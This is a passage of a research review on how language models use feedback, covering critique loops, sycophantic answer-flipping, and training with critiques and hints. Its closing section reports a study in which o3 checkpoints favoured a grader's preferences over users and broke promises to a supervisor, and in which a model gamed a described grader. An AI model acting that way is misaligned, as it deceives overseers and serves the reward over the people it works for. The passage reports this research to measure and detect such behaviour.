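### Why students repeat a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why students resist correct feedback and found little support for three of them. Students resisted feedback no more on questions about famous people and things than on questions about obscure ones, with fame measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. They did not resist noticeably more on problems that needed more steps of reasoning. Different models also kept getting mostly different questions wrong, so the resistance doesn't seem to be caused by particular questions.

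Confidence did predict resistance. The researchers sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped identical final answers, and computed the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i. H is zero if all 50 answers agree and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two answers. After feedback, students corrected almost none of their initial errors on the questions with the lowest entropy, but between 40% and 80% on questions with higher entropy.

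This explanation is weaker than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues drew the samples after the student had read the feedback. When a student gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the low entropy is partly just another measure of the resistance it is meant to explain. A student whose answers vary would also do better on blind retries. When they instead measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, confidence predicted whether that answer was right but not how much the student would improve.

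Asking a student whether it will act on feedback does not reliably show whether it will. After reading the feedback, students answered more than 95% of the time that they understood it and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often failed to update it.

The researchers also tried to make the student vary its answers. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round barely helped, because the new answers were different but mostly still wrong. Results were better when they also drew 25 answers per round and discarded any that repeated an earlier one. The two Llama-4 models tested improved substantially, though both remained below the ceiling. On a four-option question, this filter ensures success by the fourth round if at least one of the 25 samples is new each time, so the remaining GPQA failures seem to be questions on which all 25 samples repeated rejected options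 round after round. The filter adds samples without making the student use the critique, and Jiang and colleagues did not test how much the same sampling would help without any critique.

Students may fail to act on correct feedback partly because seeing a failed attempt and its error message makes them more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six very small models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, that sent commands to other software or repaired short programs. Adding a failed command and its error message to the prompt, as is usual practice, raised that command's probability among four candidates from 6% to 54%.

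To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the command had been received. 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying text from the prompt rather than misunderstanding the error. In program repair, the error message made the model slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

Telling the model not to repeat the command made no difference, but replacing the command with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failure and starting again was the worst option, because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same output for the same prompt. Li and Li got better results from fresh starts on Lean proofs, where they sampled several different attempts.

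The students in the Johns Hopkins experiment also had every earlier answer in their prompts, so copying could have contributed to their failures. But they were far larger than the models Gumaan tested, and Gumaan found that the copying effect weakened as models got larger.

### Thirteen models as student and teacher

Jiang and colleagues varied the feedback but used only a few students and teachers. Cupiał and colleagues had thirteen open models, ranging from 1 to 120 billion parameters, play both roles, for a total of 169 pairs on each of four tasks. In the main runs, the teacher did not have the answer, but it saw test results in programming and a program's report on the student's grid in the visual puzzles.

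The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts. In the first condition, the student received its last attempt with no comments and was asked to correct it. In the second, the same model also acted as the teacher.

| Task | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Average of all 13 teachers | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 43.9 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
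| Codeforces (programming) | 52.8 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 68.7 |
| Linguini (unfamiliar languages) | 12.0 | 12.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 18.2 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 |

Feedback from the same model added little on average, but its effect varied widely between students. On Omni-MATH, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 34.4% with plain retries to 62.9%, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 67.8% to 61.5%. Six of the thirteen students did worse with their own feedback than with none.

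Part of the large gain on the visual puzzles did not come from feedback. Gemma4-31B solved about 53% of them on its first attempt in the feedback runs but only 10.5% on its first attempt in the retry runs. It had received no feedback before the first attempt in either case, so something else must have gone wrong in the retry runs, perhaps in the format of the answers. Without Gemma4-31B, the lead of same-model feedback over retries falls from 8.7 points to about 5.

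The last column is too high for a different reason. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of thirteen teachers for each student after seeing the final scores, which someone setting up a loop can't do. The highest of thirteen scores is also usually partly due to luck. If thirteen equally good teachers each had a score with a random error of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 3 points above their true level.

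The column showing the average of all teachers avoids this problem. By that measure, feedback beat retries by 8.2 points in mathematics, 7.6 in programming and 2.4 on the language puzzles, roughly half or less of the lead in the last column. But the average understates the benefit of feedback, because it includes weak teachers that nobody would choose, such as a 1-billion-parameter Llama. In mathematics, the true lead is probably near the figure in the last column, since Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for ten of the thirteen students. On the language puzzles, five different models were each the best teacher for at least one student, so luck may have played a larger part.

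Some of the biggest gains may come from teachers leaking answers. Llama-1B solved 1.8% of the programming problems with plain retries and 21.3% with its best teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. A model this weak at programming probably didn't learn to program from a few hints, and the researchers' leak audit didn't cover programming.

### How much depends on the student

Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the student's ability to use feedback matters more than who gives it. Across the 169 student-teacher pairs, they measured how well knowing only the student or only the teacher predicted the gain from the first attempt to the tenth.

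| Task | Variation explained by the student | Variation explained by the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 85.8% | 9.3% |
| Codeforces | 82.7% | 9.7% |
| Linguini | 79.9% | 13.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 96.3% | 1.2% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different ranges, 77.1% to 96.5% for the student and 1.3% to 12.4% for the teacher, but the conclusion is the same.

I don't think these figures establish the conclusion, because the gain includes what the student would have gained by retrying alone. That part varies widely between students and doesn't depend on the teacher. On Omni-MATH, Llama-1B gained 7.4 points from retries alone, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 49.6. Differences between students would therefore explain much of the variation even if no student used the feedback. The calculation should start from each pair's gain minus the student's gain from retries alone, which would be easy to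 compute from the existing data.

Even after this correction, students differ in how much they gain from advice. On Omni-MATH with the best teacher, Qwen3.5-9B finished 33.6 points above its own retry score. GPT-OSS-120B finished only 1.9 points above its own, partly because it was already close to the highest score any student reached. A better first attempt does not always lead to better use of feedback. On the language puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B started at 13.7% and Gemma4-31B at 9.5%, but after ten attempts with an average teacher, GPT-OSS-120B had reached 25.4% and Gemma4-31B 36.8%.

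The choice of teacher still affects how well a particular student does. The gap between a student's results with its best and worst teachers averaged 15.8 points in mathematics and 16.3 in programming. A teacher's skill at solving the problems only roughly predicted its skill at teaching. In about 30% to 40% of comparisons between two teachers, the same student did better with the weaker solver.

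The second attempt, the first with feedback, produced between 30.5% and 58.1% of the total gain, and the first five attempts together produced between 70.8% and 86.8%. Retrying without feedback would also produce most of its gain early, so this pattern isn't evidence that students use early advice better than late advice. The figures suggest that a limit of about five attempts would keep most of the gain.

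In the main runs, the students saw only their latest attempt and the feedback on it. When Cupiał and colleagues let the four Gemma models see five earlier rounds, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose by 9.4 points in mathematics and 12.3 in programming. This conflicts with the evidence that failed attempts in the prompt do harm. But much of the benefit may have come from teachers diagnosing errors better, since they also saw the longer history. The programming gain was about 21 points when the teacher was the better solver and 5 otherwise.

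Giving the teacher the answer helped on some tasks more than others. The share of language puzzles solved more than doubled, as described earlier, while the share of visual puzzles solved rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. In mathematics, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose from 42.8% to 47.5% with the final answer and to 47.1% with a full solution. In programming, where the teacher already had the test results, reference solutions added less than a point. The answer seems to help when the teacher couldn't have worked out what was wrong without it. Even with a teacher that knew the answer, students failed to solve over half of the language puzzles in ten attempts, much as in the Johns Hopkins experiment.

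### Giving up a right answer

A student that changed its answer at every objection would abandon correct answers as well as wrong ones. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models change their answers when challenged, in a test called the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with a line such as "Are you sure?". Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

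The challenges contained no information about the question, but every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points in Laban and colleagues' experiments, because 88.4% of its first answers were right.

Wording mattered a lot. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered scores by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. When a teacher wrongly rejects a correct answer, its feedback is closer to the second wording and usually includes an argument.

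Those models are out of date, but recent work finds the same behavior in small models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pressure, two models gave up right answers 41.8% and 43.1% of the time and corrected wrong answers only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. By the earlier formula for revision without a checker, r/(r + c), repeated challenges at those rates would move accuracy toward about 24%.

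Larger models respond better to pushback. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the smallest models spoiled right answers at three to five times the rate they repaired wrong ones. The two rates were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the ratio was 0.7 at 14 billion, although the repair rates rest on relatively few cases. These results contradicted the researchers' advance prediction that pushback would do more harm than good at every size.

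If the rates are equal, the same formula gives an accuracy limit of 50%, which is still bad for a student that is usually right. At a ratio of 0.7 the limit is 59%, so indiscriminate criticism would lower the accuracy of any student that starts above 59%.

Size alone doesn't solve the problem, either. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models' correct answers to MMLU questions with model-written arguments for a wrong option. The models gave up between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Longer arguments worked no better on average, but every model changed its answer more often when told that the argument was its own, by 7.1 points on average. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation, far more than which model wrote the argument.

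This test included only questions that the model had got right, so a model that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The same model would do very poorly in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. To tell whether a model judges criticism well or just ignores it, researchers need to challenge both right and wrong answers and count the changes to each separately.

Tests of whether students act on feedback also need a control, because a model may change its answer without being challenged. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models, each paired with a copy that left out the challenge. The models that yielded most to a flat contradiction were not generally the ones that yielded most to a question. Challenges had several times more effect when a model was nearly undecided, but about half of the most affected cases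 involved answers the model had been certain of. When a question had a true answer, one model worked it out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably keep a student from giving up a correct answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes how reasoning models did so over eight rounds of challenge. Some dropped a correct answer after a simple question that contained nothing new, some deferred to a claim of authority or consensus, and some adopted a wrong answer the challenger had suggested and then justified it. Claude 4.5 switched back and forth between answers in 94 runs, which the researchers attribute to reasoning that got worse in later rounds.

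*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that the same models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, can be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. Unlike people, models can be asked for their confidence with no memory of their first answer. Comparing the two conditions showed that having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed, and departed from what Bayes' rule would recommend. A student model like this could keep a wrong answer on one question and give up a right one on the next, regardless of how good the criticism was.

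## Training models on critiques and hints

A student model that ignores correct feedback in one conversation will probably ignore it in the next, because the feedback loop doesn't change its parameters. Reinforcement learning can change them, and researchers have used it to train students to act on feedback, to train teachers to write critiques that lead to better revisions, and to help students learn from problems they can't yet solve alone.

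### Practice conversations for the student

Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind turn ordinary problems with checkable answers into practice conversations:

1. The student attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer.
2. If the answer is correct, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher, which can be the same model with privileged information, comments on it without stating the answer.
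4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its prompt. If it runs out of turns, the reward is 0.
5. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make successful conversations more likely.

The student earns nothing for agreeing with the teacher or mentioning its comments. Feedback helps it only by leading to a correct answer.

The researchers compared this with two methods that train on single answers. In supervised training, the student imitates written solutions. In single-turn reinforcement learning, it gets one attempt and no feedback. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, on olympiad problems and tested it on 500 others. All three methods improved the first answer by a similar amount. But when the students then received feedback, the one trained on conversations did better than the others, and its lead grew with each turn. The same training, on harder problems,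 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on graduate-level applied mathematics problems almost to that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A conversation of several turns also gives the student more practice per problem than a single answer. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested whether this explained the advantage. Social meta-learning, a term from child psychology, means learning how to learn from other people. The team gave single-turn training 32 attempts per problem instead of 8, to match conversations of up to four turns. The resulting student did about as well on the first answer but again fell behind as the conversation went on.

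Cook and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning worked better than training the student to imitate successful conversations. A student trained on four-turn conversations kept improving over ten turns. A stronger teacher helped a lot when it gave feedback during the test but made little difference during training, so a developer doesn't need a stronger model to train a student this way.

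### Transfer to other tasks

Training on mathematics also improved how well the students used feedback in other subjects. The table gives the percentage of problems Gemini 2.5 Flash solved with a teacher's help after training only on mathematics.

| Task | No extra training | Single-turn training | Conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
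| Linguini (unfamiliar languages) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The average gain was about 7 points, but two thirds of it came from the language puzzles, where Cupiał and colleagues found that giving the teacher the answer helped most. The gains of 3 to 4 points on the other two tasks are probably a better guide to what to expect elsewhere. Cook and colleagues found that practice on mathematics helped Gemma use feedback on code, and vice versa.

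Klissarov and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without a teacher on ten interactive tasks, such as poker and movie recommendation. Conversation training raised the average score by nearly 5 points, while single-turn training left it about the same. Over 80% of the gain came from three tasks: solving a word-grouping puzzle (from 53% to 72%), finding a way through a maze (75% to 87.5%) and working out a circuit (17.9% to 26.4%). The code-editing score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

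### Using feedback or just changing the answer

Before this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash often repeated itself. In one example, it gave the same wrong answer three times despite precise corrections, and the third time it did no reasoning before answering. The trained version gave three different answers to the same problem, and the last was correct. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater "in-context plasticity", meaning the model changes its answers more readily in response to new information.

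But a student can also score higher just by giving more varied answers, because a problem counts as solved once any attempt is correct. Neither paper's main results include a control in which the trained student retries after being told only whether its answer was correct.

Cook and colleagues have some evidence that students learned to use the comments they received. They measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer after each comment. In a student trained on successful conversations, this probability rose during the conversation, while the untrained model showed no clear trend.

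Their other evidence comes from a test that splits a mathematics problem into pieces and reveals them one turn at a time. Each new message adds information about the problem instead of criticizing an answer. Gemma solved 92.0% of the problems when given them whole and 62.7% when given them in pieces. Single-turn training raised the score on split problems only to 63.7%, but conversation training raised it to 69.9%. The student had never practiced on incomplete problems, so it seems to have learned something broader than how to respond to a rejection.

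A student given an incomplete problem should often ask a question before answering, but it learned this only slowly from conversation training alone. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage, in which they replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions and trained it on the modified data. A copy of the student that could see the solution wrote these questions, asking for something that would help. After both stages, the student was over five times as likely to ask for clarification and made far fewer premature attempts.

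The training could also teach the student to give way to every objection. Comments arrive only after wrong answers, and they come from a teacher that knows the solution, so the student never practices defending a correct answer against a mistaken objection. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that their method might encourage sycophancy, but they did not test for it.

Leakage is another concern, because the low leak rate they report comes from tests of existing models, before any of this training. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever produces a correct answer, so it could teach a student to get the teacher to reveal too much of the answer, as Zhao and colleagues' student learned to do.

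### Learning to predict the teacher

In another version, the student also learns to predict the teacher's comments from the conversation alone, without the solution that the teacher saw. At test time, the model writes both the answers and the critiques.

This model did better on its own than with a teacher that had the solution, which surprised the researchers. The information in the critiques is unlikely to explain the result, because the model's own critiques contained nothing from outside. Predicting expert comments may have taught it more mathematics. If the researchers again counted a problem as solved once any attempt was correct, they also protected the model's correct answers from revision.

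### Rewarding the teacher for better revisions

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a teacher for each critique that led to a correct revision produced poor teachers on grade-school word problems. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the teacher's critiques became too cautious and left many wrong answers unchanged. When the reward was much larger for repairing a wrong answer than for preserving a correct one, the critiques became too aggressive and spoiled correct answers. Each reward made the teacher better at recognizing one kind of answer, correct or wrong, but worse at recognizing the other.

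They therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the teacher earns 1 point for a correct verdict on the student's answer and nothing for the student's revision. In the second, its reward is

(1 if the revision is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is correct)

with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. The teacher never sees the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student after one revision, with teachers trained in different ways. The column for revision reward only is CTRL, an earlier method.

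| Test | No teacher, first answer | Teacher trained by imitation | Revision reward only | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 63.4 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 65.8 |

The paper reports an average gain of 9.0 points over the student's first answer, so the gain includes the benefit of a second attempt. The average gain over CTRL, which also allowed a revision, was 3.9 points. The new teacher's verdicts were also more accurate, at 85.2% on MATH compared with 71.4%.

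Xi and colleagues also compared revision with extra sampling. A majority vote over revised answers did better than a majority vote over three times as many plain answers. Each revised answer takes three outputs (the answer, the critique and the revision), so both methods produced the same number of outputs. Few of the studies of critique include such a comparison. But the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning on this kind of mathematics, and the student had not. The same training might have improved the student's plain answers enough to close the gap, but none of the main baselines included it.

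### Good judges and useful teachers

A teacher can get much better at judging answers without giving better advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate good critiques. This raised the share of its verdicts that were correct on answers to the 2025 AIME from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the student's score rose only from 14.4% on its first attempts to 15.0% after it revised them using the model's feedback. Many critiques reached the correct verdict through poor reasoning, or located the error without explaining how to fix it.

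The researchers then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

(1 if the verdict is correct) + λ × (share of eight revisions that are correct)

The second term applies only when the teacher has correctly rejected a wrong answer, so the teacher gets no reward for sending back a correct one. Testing eight revisions per critique takes a lot of compute, so training began with λ = 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then switched to λ = 1. The table gives the Qwen student's accuracy after one round of feedback.

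| Teacher's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher (first answer) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Verdict reward, continued | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Rewarding successful revisions added 1.3 to 2.1 points, as the last two rows show. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts. With a stronger model that reasons at length, the revision reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered the scores on the other two tests.

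Rewarding verdicts may still have improved the advice indirectly. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen teacher's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. The finished teacher was also better at locating the first wrong step in a solution, scoring 68.0 on a benchmark for this, compared with 49.7 for the original model. It learned this without any labels showing where the errors were. Part of the gain comes from the extra computation the teacher uses to write longer critiques.

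Both teams reward a critique for producing a correct revision, and a critique can easily do that by stating the correct answer. Tang and colleagues removed likely answer leaks from the examples their teacher imitated, but their reinforcement learning reward does not penalize leaks. These teachers have no answer key, so a teacher that states the answer has solved the problem itself, and a successful revision may show only that it is good at mathematics, not that it can teach.

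### Why a student can't learn from failure alone

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The student makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each one a reward Rᵢ of 1 or 0. Training then uses the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

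If one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each wrong attempt is about −0.4. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (in practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The student learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight are correct, but then the student has less to learn.

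Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how often a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight attempts per group and a 1% chance of success on each, only 7.7% of groups are useful for training. If a hint raises the chance of success to 30%, the share rises to 94%. The share is highest when the chance of success is 50%, so a hint can also be too strong. If the student always succeeds with the hint, the advantages are zero, as they are when it always fails.

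### From a concept to a worked step

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaf-GRPO*, give hints only when the student has stopped making progress alone. For the first 15% of training, the student gets no help. After that, if all its attempts at a problem fail, it receives hints from three levels in turn, each more concrete than the last:

- a knowledge hint, which names the concept or formula it needs
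- a planning hint, which outlines an approach
- a solution hint, which gives a step of the calculation

Within each level, the student gets the hint a little at a time. As soon as it produces a correct solution, that solution replaces one of the failed attempts in the group, and training continues as usual. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote the hints beforehand from worked solutions.

The researchers tested five models without hints on seven sets of mathematics problems. Average scores were 2.7 to 5.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the most, from 45.2% to 50.9%. LUFFY, an earlier method that lets the student learn directly from complete expert solutions, reached 46.6%, which suggests that the gain did not come simply from access to worked solutions.

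The 44.3% relative improvement on AIME 2024 highlighted in the abstract is a rise from 9 to 13 correct answers out of 30. A few extra correct answers can also noticeably change the average, because it gives every set of problems equal weight. Three quarters of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from the three smallest sets, where it solved ten more problems out of 100. On the four larger sets, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 points.

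The gradual approach seems to matter. Giving only solution hints lowered the average from 50.9% to 48.4%, and giving each whole hint at once lowered it to 47.7%. Offering hints from the beginning lowered it to about 46%, hardly better than training without hints. The researchers think the student came to depend on the help.

Over the first 300 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from solving a problem only with a hint to solving it alone 2,670 times. With ordinary GRPO, the same model went from complete failure to success 1,123 times. The difference was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 483 cases using hints and 434 using ordinary GRPO.

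### Hints the student writes for itself

In Liao and colleagues' method, the student writes its own hints. If all its attempts at a problem fail, a copy of the student reads a reference solution and writes a short plan. The student then makes a new group of attempts with the plan in its prompt. If these also fail, the next plan reveals more. The copy that writes the hints is updated during training, so the hints adjust to what the student can do.

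On six benchmarks, with no hints at test time, the method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. These gains are smaller than Scaf-GRPO's, but the two papers used different training data and tests.

Hints helped more clearly when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on 4,500 problems that were too hard to provide any signal in ordinary training. Without hints, its test scores rose slightly and then fell, apparently because it overfitted to the few problems it could solve. With its own updated hints, its scores rose steadily.

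### Training on critiques and then removing them

Critique-GRPO uses feedback on the student's own failures instead of a hint. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Scaf-GRPO, compared verdicts, answers and critiques for this method. If every attempt at a problem fails, the student revises each one in response to a critique. The program adds a few of the revisions to the original attempts, preferring correct ones, and trains the student on both.

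Scaf-GRPO and self-hinting keep the hint in the prompt during the update, so the student practices solving problems with a hint. Any ability to solve them without one has to transfer from that practice. Critique-GRPO removes the failed attempt and the critique from the prompt during the update, so the student learns to produce the corrected solution from the question alone.

Removing the critique or hint from the update can make training unstable, because the student may have been very unlikely to write the revised solution from the question alone. Liao and colleagues report this instability after dropping the hint. Critique-GRPO tries to limit it by using only a few revisions and reweighting their tokens. In a correct revision, tokens the student would rarely have chosen count for more.

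Critique-GRPO improved Qwen3-8B by about 4.5% over ordinary GRPO, averaged over eight sets of problems. When the student wrote its own critiques during training, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for GRPO, a difference of five problems. At test time, the student gave a single answer without a critique.

In all three methods, the student kept at least part of its gain after the help was removed. Extra attempts and leaked answers during the test can't explain this, because the student answered only once and had no teacher. But the gain doesn't show that the content of a critique matters in training, because any method that produces a correct solution to a hard problem would restore the missing training signal.

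### Learning to please the checker

Training against a checker rewards answers that the checker accepts. A student that tries to satisfy the checker will behave just like one that tries to do the task well, unless the checker rewards something else.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI describe a way to test for reward-seeking, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

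A model may recognize such a prompt as a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs through training instead. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another, and the second copy's documents swapped the two styles. If both copies tend to write in the style they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over its users'.

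*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership, but changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In the results for individual tasks, the trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

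The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and very dishonest when it believed that only its developers wanted honesty. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

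To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement usually identified the right party. But for the version trained to please users, it pointed slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests. They think this version had not learned its preference well, but the result also leaves some doubt about the measurement.

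This is only indirect evidence about training on critiques, because the o3 run was not a teacher-student loop. The risk is probably greater with a judge model, whose critiques show the student what the judge rewards, than with a program that checks a final answer. None of the studies of critique or hint training described above measured reward-seeking. Higher scores from the same checker can't reveal it, so Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for it at several points during training.
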